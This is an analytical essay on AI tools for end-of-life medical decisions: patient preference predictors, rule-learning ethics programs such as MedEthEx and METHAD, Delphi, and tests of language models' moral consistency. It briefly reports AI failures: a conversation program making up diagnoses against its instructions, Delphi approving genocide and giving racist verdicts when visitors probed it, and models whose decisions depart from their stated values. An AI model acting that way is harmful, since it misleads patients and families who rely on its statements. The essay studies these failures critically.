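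Earp and colleagues imagine such a model also giving reasons for its predictions. In their example, the model predicts that a man called John would not want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate with his family. It cites an email he wrote in 1990, after a friend's father had a stroke, saying he would never want to live like that. The family could then consider how much weight to give the email.

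It isn't obvious what such a model should predict. Somebody with a morbid fear of needles might have refused a life-saving drip even though she very much wanted to live. Earp and colleagues think the model should aim for treatment that fits her deeper values, rather than reproduce a refusal that came from panic. That is sensible, but it makes the model harder to test. A researcher can check a prediction against what a patient says, but to check it against her deeper values, somebody has to decide which of her statements express them.

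The model also raises a privacy problem, because Ruth's messages contain other people's secrets as well as her own. Earp and colleagues want people to choose in advance which data the model may use. A hospital could also, they note, run an open-source model on its own computers to keep the data in the building. If a patient never gave consent, they would either let her surrogate consent for her or restrict the model to material she had made public. The second option would leave the model relying on social media, where people often present a flattering version of themselves.

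### What researchers have built

As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished their own prototype. They point to one from Starke, Jox and colleagues, published in NEJM AI in 2025, which used different machine-learning methods to predict patients' preferences. Its average accuracy was "up to 70.6%", which its developers called equal to or better than typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy. Starke and Jox had earlier criticised the personalised predictor.

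The result is promising, but 70.6% is less than three points above the figure for surrogates, which comes from different patients answering different questions. To tell whether the prototype learned anything about individuals, readers would also need to know how often guessing the most popular answer would have been right.

Earp and colleagues place more hope in an experiment by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind. An AI interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then had a language model answer survey questions as each person would. The simulated answers matched the real ones about 85% as well as people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

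The 85% is relative to how often people repeat their own answers after two weeks. If they repeat 80% of them, a model that does 85% as well gets 68% right, the same figure as for surrogates. The experiment therefore did not show the "something like 85% accuracy" that Earp and colleagues rightly say would be much better than most surrogates manage. Its questions also came from a general social survey rather than from a hospital.

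Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that the simulation worked quite differently from the proposed predictor. The simulation's model was given each person's whole interview to read before it answered, but fine-tuning a model on years of emails leaves only statistical traces of those emails in it. She therefore expects the predictor to do worse.

Earp and colleagues also cite a study by Nolan and colleagues, in which language models gave medically reasonable recommendations based on simulated notes and profiles of patients' values. None of this evidence comes from tests on unconscious patients.

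It is hard to design a proper test of these predictors. If doctors follow a prediction and the patient dies, nobody can ask her whether it was right. If she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues suggest asking people who have capacity what they would want in imagined cases, then testing how well predictors and surrogates predict their answers. Researchers could also compare predictions made from older data with what people say shortly before they lose capacity and, where possible, after they recover. Earp and colleagues admit that these tests won't remove the uncertainty, but point out that surrogates face it too.

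### Marchegiani's dilemma

Even an accurate personalised model may be the wrong tool. Marchegiani argues that if a patient's messages and records contain evidence of what she would want, the family should read that evidence directly, and the model is unnecessary. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from text written by millions of strangers. It is then a population model that appears to be personal, and families may trust it more than they should.

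Her example is Alice, who is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash and will be completely paralysed if she survives. In one version, Alice told a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and "hooked to a machine". The model correctly predicts that she would refuse life support. But Alice's family learns more from the conversation, because they can see that her remark was recent, serious and part of a long discussion, and fine-tuning removes this context.

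In another version, Alice never wrote anything relevant. The model still answers, perhaps in a style that her family recognises as hers.

Marchegiani thinks a third version is the most realistic. Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated this teaching. Lately she has told a friend that she has doubts, but she still repeats the teaching to her family because she fears their judgment. A model that learns from how often she expressed each view will probably predict that she would want to stay on life support. Developers could give more weight to recent or private messages, but what she told her friend and what she told her family are both recent and private.

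Marchegiani's alternative is a "patient preference retriever", which searches the patient's writings and returns exact quotations for and against the treatment, each with its date, source and a link to the conversation. In Ruth's case, it might find a message from the week she visited her uncle that explains what had upset her. Her husband could learn more from that message than from a prediction.

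Earp and colleagues published their defence a month before Marchegiani's article, so it is not a reply to her, but it contains a partial answer. They claim that a model could infer a person's underlying pattern of preferences from more material than any relative could remember or read. If so, the dilemma leaves out a case. Ruth may never have mentioned ventilators, but statistical models are good at combining many weak clues, and hundreds of small remarks about independence, pain, her daughter and her work could together be good evidence, even though no single remark would be worth showing to her husband.

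Marchegiani could reply that nobody would know whether the model had done this or had guessed. She says there is currently no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's output to a particular message. This is a serious problem for the example of John's email, since a language model can produce a convincing quotation that nobody wrote. His family would have to look for the original email, which would mean using the model as a search engine.

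But Nicholas's experiments point to a weakness in retrieval. If surrogates rely on their own preferences when the patient's wishes are unclear, they can easily do the same with a page of conflicting quotations. Ruth's husband might well remember the quotations that support his own view. Marchegiani accepts that her system would leave more to interpretation, but thinks a family should see any conflicting evidence. She also concedes that it would expose more private information than a predictor would, and suggests that an outsider bound by confidentiality could check the results before the family sees them.

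On present evidence, retrieval looks like the better place to start, because a family can see when it has found nothing. Researchers could test whether prediction adds anything by giving some surrogates the retrieved quotations, others the model's prediction and others both, then seeing whose answers come closest to what the patients say they want.

### Preferences that change

Any method that relies on a patient's past statements can go wrong if she has changed her mind. Prince and colleagues cite research on patients with advance directives in which only 70% of preferences about end-of-life care were stable over time. Ahmad calls it the "frozen self" error when a model presents a patient's old values as current ones.

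Wilkinson and colleagues describe the case of Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a heart transplant, though doctors thought she would probably die within months without one. She later accepted it, and at 18 said she was glad she had. A model trained on everything she said while refusing would probably have predicted that she would keep refusing.

Advance directives go out of date as well, and so do relatives' memories. Earp and colleagues argue that a predictor might be more current than either, because it could include messages from the patient's last few weeks. This helps if she changed her mind before losing capacity, but not if the illness would have changed it. People often cannot foresee how they would feel about living with a severe disability, so even a perfect prediction of what Ruth would have said last month may differ from what she would say after a year with her injury.

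To deal with this, some of the same researchers have proposed a "digital life model", which would simulate how a person's values might change. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that it would combine the person's current values with evidence on how similar people expected to feel in the situation and how they felt once they were in it. This would bring back the reliance on similar people that the personalised model was meant to avoid. I would also ask whether doctors should follow the values Ruth had before her fall or those she might come to have after it, which no data can settle.

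### Unfairness between groups and faiths

A population model would use traits such as ethnicity and religion because they help predict what people want. Ahmad notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. Some of the difference reflects what patients want, and some reflects mistrust caused by how hospitals have treated patients in the past. A model trained on hospital records would learn the difference but not the reasons for it.

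Developers could force the model to recommend such orders equally often for every group. But if more patients in one group want resuscitation, equal rates would mean overriding some of their wishes. Developers could instead require equal error rates. In the earlier example, the model was wrong about 100 of 250 believers, or 40%, and about 50 of the other 750, or 7%. The model predicts less accurately for believers because they disagree more among themselves, and adjusting the threshold would not identify which of them would refuse.

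A patient's religion and culture also affect who she thinks should decide. Ahmad describes Confucian traditions in which families usually make such decisions together, and Islamic ethics, which treats life as a trust from God and values consultation between relatives and doctors. A patient from either tradition might want her family to decide for her. Even an accurate prediction of her own preference would then be the wrong basis for the decision.

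Ahmad expects models that use a patient's own data to be much fairer, and they should be for patients who have written a lot. But for someone who rarely writes anything down, the model has to fall back on its general training, and Marchegiani cites research showing that the training text is biased and culturally unrepresentative. If the patients whom the general model represents worst also leave fewer written records, they could be the ones who depend on it most.

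### Prediction and consent

Even if a model could predict Ruth's choice perfectly, she would not have made that choice herself. Buchanan and Brock make this point about advance directives, and the philosopher Marco Annoni raises it as an objection to personalised predictors.

 

As Marchegiani reports his view, respecting a patient's autonomy requires a preference she expressed through an act of self-determination. Ruth might have told a friend that ventilators horrified her but never decided to refuse one.

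According to Funer and Hempeler, Earp and colleagues agree that respect for autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences. They think it comes in degrees, so following a documented decision respects autonomy more than following a prediction, and following a prediction respects it more than having nothing to follow. This seems right for a patient who left no instructions, because her surrogate has to predict her wishes anyway. The objection matters more if hospitals start to treat a confident prediction as permission.

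A person could, however, consent to the method. Refolo and colleagues describe a survey of 1,169 people who imagined losing capacity in a car accident. Of these, 78.9% would want a preference predictor to play a part in their treatment decisions, and 15.2% would not. In another study, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates were in favour. If Ruth had signed a form asking for a predictor, her doctors would be respecting her choice by consulting one. But she signed nothing, and a hospital that used predictors on everyone by default would act against the wishes of roughly one patient in seven.

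Critics also worry that her husband would find it hard to argue with a numerical prediction and would feel he had to justify disagreeing. Earp and colleagues answer that families should be free to ignore the prediction or not to see it at all, unless the patient is known to have wanted it. They add that disagreeing with the prediction might help a surrogate notice that he is thinking of his own needs. It might equally add to his distress, and they accept that only testing will show which.

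### Asking people while they can still answer

The simplest way to avoid all these problems is to ask people in advance. Critics quoted by Earp and colleagues say hospitals would do more good by spending the money for predictors on advance directives. Earp and colleagues reply that hospitals have promoted advance care planning (discussing and recording a person's wishes for future treatment) for decades with limited success. They cite a review by Morrison and colleagues that found no evidence that planning changes end-of-life decisions or makes treatment more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler instead respond to the disappointing results by calling for better planning tools, including AI, because a recorded decision has an authority that a prediction lacks.

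Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, tried one such tool in a hospital emergency department. Nearly 75% of older adults visit an emergency department in their last six months of life, but doctors there spend about 16 minutes with each patient, and a serious illness conversation that follows a standard guide often takes more than 20. The researchers built ED GOAL-AI, a voice program that used a small language model running on local equipment. They fine-tuned the model on 500 synthetic conversations generated from transcripts of real ones.

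The program asks five questions, including what a good day looks like, what matters most about future care, and what would be most important if time became short. The researchers instructed it never to offer a diagnosis, a prognosis or treatment advice.

Fifty-five patients with an average age of 74 tried the program. Twenty qualified because of a serious illness and 35 because of their age. Forty-nine finished the conversation, which took four and a half minutes on average, and 52 called the program "completely respectful". On a five-point scale of how well they felt heard and understood, patients gave their doctors 4.49 and the program 4.25, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a group of this size.

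In one early conversation, the program made up diagnostic statements despite its instructions. In two others, it kept repeating a question. The researchers traced these faults to how it stored the conversation, and saw no more technical failures after fixing this. The program also told several tearful patients "I completely understand", which doctors learn not to say.

These results show that many older patients will talk to such a program. The study had no comparison group, however, and the patients rated their doctors in general, not a doctor asking the same five questions. The researchers also did not measure whether anyone later used the answers to guide treatment, which is the purpose of asking. Most patients were white (89%), and all spoke English. Like the Pennsylvania prompts, the program would have missed Ruth, who was 58 and not seriously ill before her fall.

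In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) let people train an AI agent to speak for them. They ran four workshops in Singapore with 15 people aged 40 or over, most of whom had personal or family experience of life-limiting illness. Six could not name anyone they trusted to be their proxy. The participants told the agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which activities and goals mattered to them and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then said whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped in each of five situations, ranging from a treatable infection to having only weeks to live. They saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons only after answering, and their feedback went into its instructions for the next situation.

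Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%), but in nine of those 65 cases they had first chosen the opposite and switched after reading the agent's reasons. The agent matched people's own prior choices only 56 times (75%). Based on the choices that Sim and colleagues list, guessing the majority's answer in each situation would have been right 53 times. With all the personal information, the agent therefore got only three more answers right out of 75, a difference that could easily be luck in such a small study.

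The nine reversals matter more than the score. The participants may have reconsidered and found the agent's reasons better than their own, as they might after a good conversation with a doctor, or they may have deferred to a fluent explanation. Either way, a prediction that persuades people will look more accurate than it was, much as a mortality predictor does when doctors act on it. Nine of the 15 participants also revised at least one of their stated preferences during the session, often after a situation raised something they had not considered.

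Some participants wanted the agent to help them clarify their values or to teach them what such decisions involve. Others wanted it to defend their wishes if their relatives disagreed, or to act as their proxy with a human approving each decision.

A predictor could also help a person write an advance directive while she still has capacity. Earp and colleagues welcome Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that it fill in a draft for her to correct and approve. Her approval would make the predicted choices her own decision. Sim's participants readily changed their answers, so the program should ask her what she wants before showing her the draft.

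## Programs that learn ethical rules from ethicists' verdicts

Deciding whether to stop Ruth's ventilator takes moral judgment, even with a forecast and a predicted preference. Two research groups have tried to program part of this kind of judgment by giving a computer cases that ethicists had already judged and having it work out how to judge new ones.

### Turning a case into numbers

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, began with the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. Their program Jeremy asked the user how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be for each person it affected, on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely that effect was. It multiplied the two numbers for each person, added up the results and recommended the action with the highest total. The Andersons moved on from this theory because most ethicists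 reject some of its conclusions, such as that it could be right to kill one person to save five.

The Andersons turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that any of them can give way to a stronger one. Ross offered only intuition as a way to tell which duty is stronger in a particular case. The Andersons hoped a program could learn to make this judgment from examples.

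Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe their program MedEthEx in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*. It addresses a single question, whether a health worker should accept a competent adult's refusal of a treatment the worker recommended or try again to change the patient's mind. The program compares the two options on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. These come from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. MedEthEx leaves out the book's fourth principle, justice.

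A person has to score each option on each duty. For avoiding harm, −2 means the option will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented, and +2 means it will probably prevent such harm. Scores for the duty to do good are similar, but measure improvements in the patient's quality of life. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not, for example because the patient has misunderstood his illness or is acting out of an irrational fear.

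Anderson and her colleagues trained the program on four cases. The table shows the scores for accepting each refusal. For trying again, the harm and good scores have the opposite sign, and the autonomy score is −1.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | −2 | −2 | +2 | Accept |
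| A drug that would ease some symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0 | −1 | +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | −1 | −1 | +1 | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because he is depressed and resigned to being an outcast | 0 | −2 | +1 | Try again |

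### Finding a rule that fits

Inductive logic programming searches for general rules that fit a set of examples. MedEthEx had eight examples: the four cases with the right option marked as better, and the same four with the options swapped to serve as wrong answers. For each right answer, the program measures how far the better option is ahead or behind on each duty and treats these differences as requirements. It then loosens the requirements as far as it can without accepting any of the wrong answers.

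In the case of the man with cancer, trying again scores +1 on avoiding harm and accepting scores −1, so trying again is 2 points ahead. It is also 2 points ahead on doing good and 2 behind on autonomy. The program learned from this case that an option is better if it is at least 1 point ahead on avoiding harm and no more than 2 behind on autonomy, whatever its score for doing good.

The program had to keep the requirement about harm because of the man with the virus. In his case, trying again also scores 2 points higher on doing good and 2 points lower on autonomy, but it makes no difference to harm, and the verdict was to accept his decision.

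If the man with cancer had understood his illness and still refused, accepting his refusal would have scored +2 on autonomy. Trying again would then be 3 points behind, too many for the same part of the rule to apply. The part learned from the religious patient would apply instead, and the worker should accept the refusal.

The rule is that a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would lead to any harm or a severe loss of good. Otherwise, the worker should accept it.

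Only 18 combinations of scores are possible (3 × 3 × 2). Accepting a refusal can involve no, some or severe harm and no, some or severe loss of good, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not. The rule accepts all nine fully autonomous refusals and challenges seven of the other nine.

Four verdicts were enough to settle 18 cases. Twelve of the 14 new answers follow from the training cases by common sense. If a worker should accept an informed refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should also accept one that will harm him less. The other two are plausible extrapolations to uninformed refusals that cause harm but don't deprive the patient of any improvement in his quality of life.

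### The medication robot

In *Robot Be Good*, published in Scientific American, the Andersons describe how they next gave a similar rule to Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. A doctor or other overseer tells the robot when the medicine is due, how much harm missing it could cause and how soon, and how much good it could do and how soon that benefit would be lost. The robot recalculates its scores as time passes and reminds the patient once its rule favours doing so. It emails the overseer only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit, so it might email the same day about a missed heart drug but never about a missed vitamin tablet.

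The learning happened while the Andersons were designing the robot, so the robot does not revise its rule as it works with patients. Unlike MedEthEx's rule, the one they give for the robot makes no exception for fully autonomous refusals. The robot should challenge a patient whenever failing to do so would allow harm or severely neglect the patient's welfare. This seems harmless in a robot that can only remind people and send emails, but a doctor who followed the same rule would keep pressing the religious patient to take his antibiotic, which MedEthEx's rule forbids.

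### METHAD

MedEthEx cannot be used in Ruth's case, because she cannot refuse a treatment. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) present METHAD, a program they built that covers patients like her. It advises for or against a medical intervention, including whether to continue or withdraw one.

METHAD has 20 inputs. For Ruth, someone would enter her present condition, what would happen without the ventilator, how much longer she might live with it, how it would affect her quality of life, and how likely these effects are. Other inputs cover her capacity, how much risk she would take, and whether she would prefer a longer life or a better one. They also cover how well any advance directive fits her situation and how well her surrogate knows her wishes. If nobody knows her wishes, the program is supposed to rely on benefits and harms alone.

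Meier and colleagues built METHAD as a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network in which each node stands for a fact, such as the patient's capacity, or an idea, such as autonomy. They decided against rules like the Andersons' because they thought that the many interacting facts in a clinical case would need a long and convoluted list, and that rules which are simply true or false are too crude for clinical ethics. METHAD has 21 nodes and 54 connections, some stronger than others. Each node adds up the values it receives, weighted by the strength of the connections, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The network repeats this until the numbers settle. The last node gives the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the intervention) to 1 (strongly in favour).

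The researchers used a genetic algorithm to set the strengths of the connections. It starts with random guesses, keeps those whose recommendations come closest to the ethicists' verdicts, combines them to make new guesses, and adds occasional random changes. The verdicts came from 69 cases in published collections. For cases published without a verdict, the researchers' own ethics team specified what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide.

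Meier and colleagues trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with different splits. They counted any output of at least 0.5 as approval. METHAD agreed with the human verdict in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. In test cases about withholding or withdrawing treatment, it agreed 83% of the time.

It did much worse on whether to provide futile treatment, agreeing in only 60% of new cases, not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss. Both figures are rough because the collection had 14 cases on withholding or withdrawing treatment and nine on futile treatment. Each test included only about three futility cases, so a single changed verdict would move the score by a third.

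The program also had trouble with competent patients who refuse life-saving treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline blood transfusions. Its recommendations to treat them were 0.3 to 0.6 too high. Most of its training cases had taught it to favour treatments that greatly lengthen life and have few side effects, and it had not learned that a competent refusal can outweigh these factors. The researchers already knew what the answer should be, so they were able to reduce the error by adding versions of the cases in which autonomy decided the outcome. To correct the program this way in Ruth's case, someone would first have to decide what to do about Ruth.

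METHAD cannot handle cases that depend on resources. Meier and colleagues left out justice because countries, and theories of justice, differ over how to allocate medical care. If Ruth's doctors wanted to stop treatment because another patient needed her bed, the program would have no input for that reason.

On their project page, *METHAD*, Meier and colleagues suggest that such programs could help train medical students or give families informal guidance in cases too minor for an ethics committee. The systematic review *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* lists METHAD as implemented only as a proof of concept.

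By 2026, general-purpose language models had largely replaced both programs as the systems researchers test on moral questions. They accept cases described in ordinary words, so nobody has to score a case first. In *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, Meier compares METHAD with ChatGPT. He finds that they differ in how easily people can interpret them and in the kinds of mistakes they make. He thinks an ideal adviser would combine their characteristics.

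### Who scores the case

People make much of the moral judgment in these programs before the programs run, when they score the cases. Without chemotherapy, the man with cancer will die a few months sooner. Anderson and colleagues count the earlier death as a harm and the lost months as a good he is denied. Another ethicist might count the loss only once, as a denied good. Accepting his refusal would then score 0, −1 and +1, the same as for the man with the virus. But the two verdicts are opposite, so no rule based on these scores could fit both, even though nothing about either patient has changed.

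The Andersons think their rule supports Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good. That support also depends on scoring the earlier death as a harm.

The hardest number to enter in METHAD for Ruth would be her future quality of life. Meier and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders often underestimate how highly disabled people rate their own lives. A doctor who scored Ruth's future too low could get a recommendation to stop treatment, which would look like the program's conclusion rather than his own.

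The scores can also easily leave out something that matters. Suppose a man with infectious tuberculosis refuses antibiotics because of long-standing religious beliefs, and fully understands that he will probably die. He gets the same scores as the religious patient in the training set, so under MedEthEx's rule the doctor should accept his refusal at once. Most doctors would surely try again, if only because he could infect his family. But MedEthEx doesn't score harm to anyone except the patient, so any rule based on its scores would treat the two men the same way.

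When ethicists' verdict on a new case conflicts with the Andersons' rule, the researchers change the rule or, in this example, add a duty to protect other people. But somebody has to notice the conflict first, and with only four training cases, there may be many left to find. METHAD had more cases, about 46 in each test, but had to use them to set the strength of 54 connections, which may help explain why it did so much better on cases it had already seen.

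It is also unclear whether people judge cases by weighing duties at all. *The four principles* reports an experiment that measured how much importance people gave to several principles of medical ethics. Participants gave avoiding harm about twice the weight of any other principle, but these weights did not predict their choices in specific scenarios. This is a good reason to learn from verdicts, as the Andersons do, rather than from what people say about their principles. The result may also mean that verdicts depend on details that a score for each duty leaves out, although the scenarios may not have set the principles against each other clearly enough.

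### Acting only where ethicists agree

The Andersons' best defence is that people can inspect a stated rule. Readers can see the problem with the cancer case only because the Andersons published their scores and their rule. If a robot challenged Ruth's husband about his own medicine, he could ask which duty it was putting first. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson contrasts this approach with deep learning systems trained on data that nobody has vetted, and doubts that anyone could guarantee their ethical behaviour. METHAD falls between the two, because its nodes have clear meanings but its recommendation comes from dozens of connections acting together.

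The Andersons respond to disagreement among ethicists by saying that a program should act on its own only where they agree. They reason that when experts with different theories judge a case the same way, their shared verdict is the best evidence available. But there is little evidence of such agreement behind MedEthEx. The verdicts it learned from came from a book by Buchanan and Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views, according to Anderson and colleagues, reflect a general consensus. A better test would be to give many ethicists the same cases separately and train the program only on those where nearly all of them agree.

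The program would also need to recognise a disputed case. MedEthEx gives an answer for all 18 combinations. METHAD can give a score near 0.5, which its developers take to mean the case needs more scrutiny. But such a score shows that the inputs conflict. The program learned from one verdict per case, so ethicists could still disagree sharply about a case that scores 0.9.

In the 2021 discussion, Susan Anderson says that only humans should make decisions about life and death, partly because even ethicists disagree about how to weigh the relevant factors. She now accepts driverless cars, because humans give the cars their rules and remain accountable, and because the cars would probably kill fewer people than human drivers do. The reason about rules and accountability would apply equally to a program that withdrew life support under a rule its designers had chosen, but the reason about fewer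 deaths would not. Everyone agrees that fewer road deaths would be better, but people disagree about whether an earlier death would be worse for Ruth than years of severe disability.

If programs may act only where ethicists agree, they can do little in end-of-life care. Most ethicists agree that doctors should respect a competent patient's informed refusal, and that they should normally follow a valid advance directive that clearly fits the situation. But few patients are still competent when doctors limit their treatment, and many, like Ruth, have no directive. Ethicists may well agree that her husband should first consider what she would have wanted, but disagree about whether he can infer that from one remark she made after visiting a nursing home.

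Even where ethicists agree, a program could help doctors, who can be tired, inexperienced or unaware of the consensus. Meier also notes that ethics committees are sometimes slow to respond. A program could warn a junior doctor at night that she is about to override a valid directive, though it could give no such warning in Ruth's case.

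## Language models that learn moral judgments from people and text

The Andersons' program learned from ethicists' verdicts on four cases, and METHAD learned from verdicts on a few dozen. In 2021, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released Delphi, a program that had learned from 1.7 million moral judgments by ordinary people. Visitors to its website could type in almost any action and get a verdict.

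*Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* reports that some clinicians now ask general-purpose language models about ethical problems at work. Delphi is still a useful starting case because its developers published the judgments it learned from and the public quickly found its mistakes.

### How Delphi learned

The developers called their collection of judgments the Commonsense Norm Bank. They compiled it entirely from existing datasets in which crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) had judged everyday situations, as they explain in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Most entries came from a dataset about social norms. The rest covered short moral stories, racist and sexist remarks, and clear-cut cases of right and wrong.

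Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give a later and more cautious account in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They started with a Google language model that already had extra training on common-sense questions, then trained it on the Norm Bank. The common-sense training matters because moral judgments often depend on plain facts. For example, it is wrong to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin because the child could get a shock.

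Jiang and colleagues trace their approach to John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that a philosopher could collect many people's judgments about many cases and look for patterns. Rawls later added that principles of justice should correct the patterns, because people can share a prejudice. Jiang's team trained their model, Delphi, on judgments without such principles, and most of the crowdworkers who supplied the judgments were educated white Americans.

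### How often Delphi agreed with people

Delphi matched the crowdworkers' verdict on 92.8% of the entries left out of its training. OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no special training for the test, scored 79.5%, and the older GPT-3 scored 60.2%.

This comparison probably makes the OpenAI models look worse than they were. Delphi had been trained on more than a million verdicts from the same datasets, so it had learned the crowdworkers' morals and also their habits of wording, such as when to call something "rude" rather than "bad". After the researchers showed GPT-3 some sample entries, its score rose to 82.8%, higher than GPT-4's score without samples. A few samples can't have taught GPT-3 much about right and wrong, so they probably showed it what kind of answer the test required.

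Delphi also reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000. Most of its ability apparently came from its earlier training.

For a harder test, the researchers wrote 259 situations by adding details to simple ones. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Whenever an added detail changed people's judgment, Delphi's rating moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it moved by the same amount.

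### What the public found

Visitors to the website soon got Delphi to produce racist and sexist verdicts, and even to approve of genocide, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children "reasonable" and spending $15 million "okay", and gave a negative verdict only at $15 billion. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that it rated becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Within days, the institute added a disclaimer, and soon afterwards it required visitors to accept conditions before asking anything.

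Delphi made some of its mistakes when a question gave a terrible act a good purpose, such as genocide "for greater good". People rarely write down that a good purpose, such as creating jobs, does not excuse genocide, so a collection of everyday judgments contains few such statements. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the developers admitting that Delphi also struggled with illegal acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry.

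Delphi's developers said it only described what people think. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that a program which gives moral verdicts on request also creates and reinforces norms, whatever its developers intend. This seems right. If a hospital's program told Ruth's husband that it was "okay" to switch off her ventilator, he would take this as permission rather than as the result of a survey of American crowdworkers.

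### Correcting Delphi

To measure bias in Delphi, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, producing statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of the statements overall and 6.07% of those about people's wealth or class. But "have the right" can describe actual conditions as well as an ideal, and people in some countries do lack these rights. When the researchers changed the wording to "should have the right", the error rate fell to 0.2%.

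They then collected new judgments on questions that Delphi had got wrong on the public website and trained it further on them. This roughly halved both error rates. This method works only for mistakes that somebody has noticed, like the repair that METHAD's developers made for patients who refuse blood.

A second repair added rules. For a question about genocide for the greater good, the system splits the action into parts and has Delphi judge each one. Delphi rates genocide as bad and achieving a greater good as good. The system then adds verdicts from general principles, such as "do not kill", and chooses the overall verdict that conflicts least with all of these, in this case that the action is wrong. Unlike Delphi alone, this version shows which considerations led to its answer.

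Neither repair did much to improve Delphi's judgments about other cultures. It correctly called greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

### How current models learn moral judgments

Current chatbots learn to predict text that includes advice columns, court rulings, sermons, novels and online arguments about who behaved badly. To predict how such passages continue, a model has to pick up the judgments that people usually make in them. It does this without being given a dataset of moral judgments like the Norm Bank.

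Developers then train the model on feedback. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher with that model. In another method, a language model criticises and rewrites draft answers according to written principles, and the chatbot learns from the improved versions. Anthropic has published principles for its Claude models. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues note in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) that, under these principles, the models should weigh "people's autonomy and right to self-determination" and the prevention of harm, among other things.

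So a current model's judgment about Ruth would reflect the views of millions of writers, the people who rated the answers and the company that wrote the principles. It would be very hard to find out which of these influences was decisive.

Delphi's main test measured how often its judgments matched people's. The quality of a model's reasons and the consistency of its judgments need separate tests. A model can match most people's judgments without being able to produce reasons for them. It can also produce excellent reasons and then fail to apply them to the next case, or consistently make a judgment that most people think is wrong.

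Current models are good at giving reasons. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites research in which people rated a language model's advice on real dilemmas higher than advice from professional ethicists. It also cites studies showing that models' decisions often depart from their stated values. People who rate advice usually see one answer at a time, so they cannot notice when the same model would advise someone else differently.

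### Lying to a dying mother

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested consistency directly. In one of their four scenarios, a woman with late-stage dementia is in her last days. Every morning she wakes terrified and asks for her husband, who died five years ago. Her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. The other scenarios concern library funding, a hospital budget and an employee who has broken company rules.

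The researchers wrote nine versions of the question for each scenario, three emphasising duties, three consequences and three character. They gave all 36 questions to Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, three fairly small models that anyone can download. They used Google's Gemini to help translate each answer into logical statements about what is required, permitted or forbidden. They then compared the three answers within each group of questions in pairs, looking for contradictions.

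In the scenario about the dying mother, seven of the nine pairs of answers to questions about duty were contradictory, which is the source of the 78% in the paper's summary. Across the other three scenarios, only two of the 27 pairs of answers to questions about duty were contradictory. When the questions about the mother emphasised consequences, one of the nine pairs was contradictory.

The 78% is weaker evidence than it sounds because the questions differed in content as well as style. One asked whether the lie was morally correct and described it as a violation of "the universal duty to always tell the truth". Another asked whether it was correct to tell her the truth and described this as rigid rule-following that would hurt a vulnerable person. A sensible person might stress different things when asked about opposite actions.

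The contradictions can also be very slight. In the example Nokhiz and colleagues work through, Llama answered once that the lie could be a justifiable act of compassion, depending on motives and consequences, and once that the right choice depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her. Most readers would see these as nearly the same view. The researchers counted them as inconsistent because a fact about motives is not the same as an obligation to weigh something.

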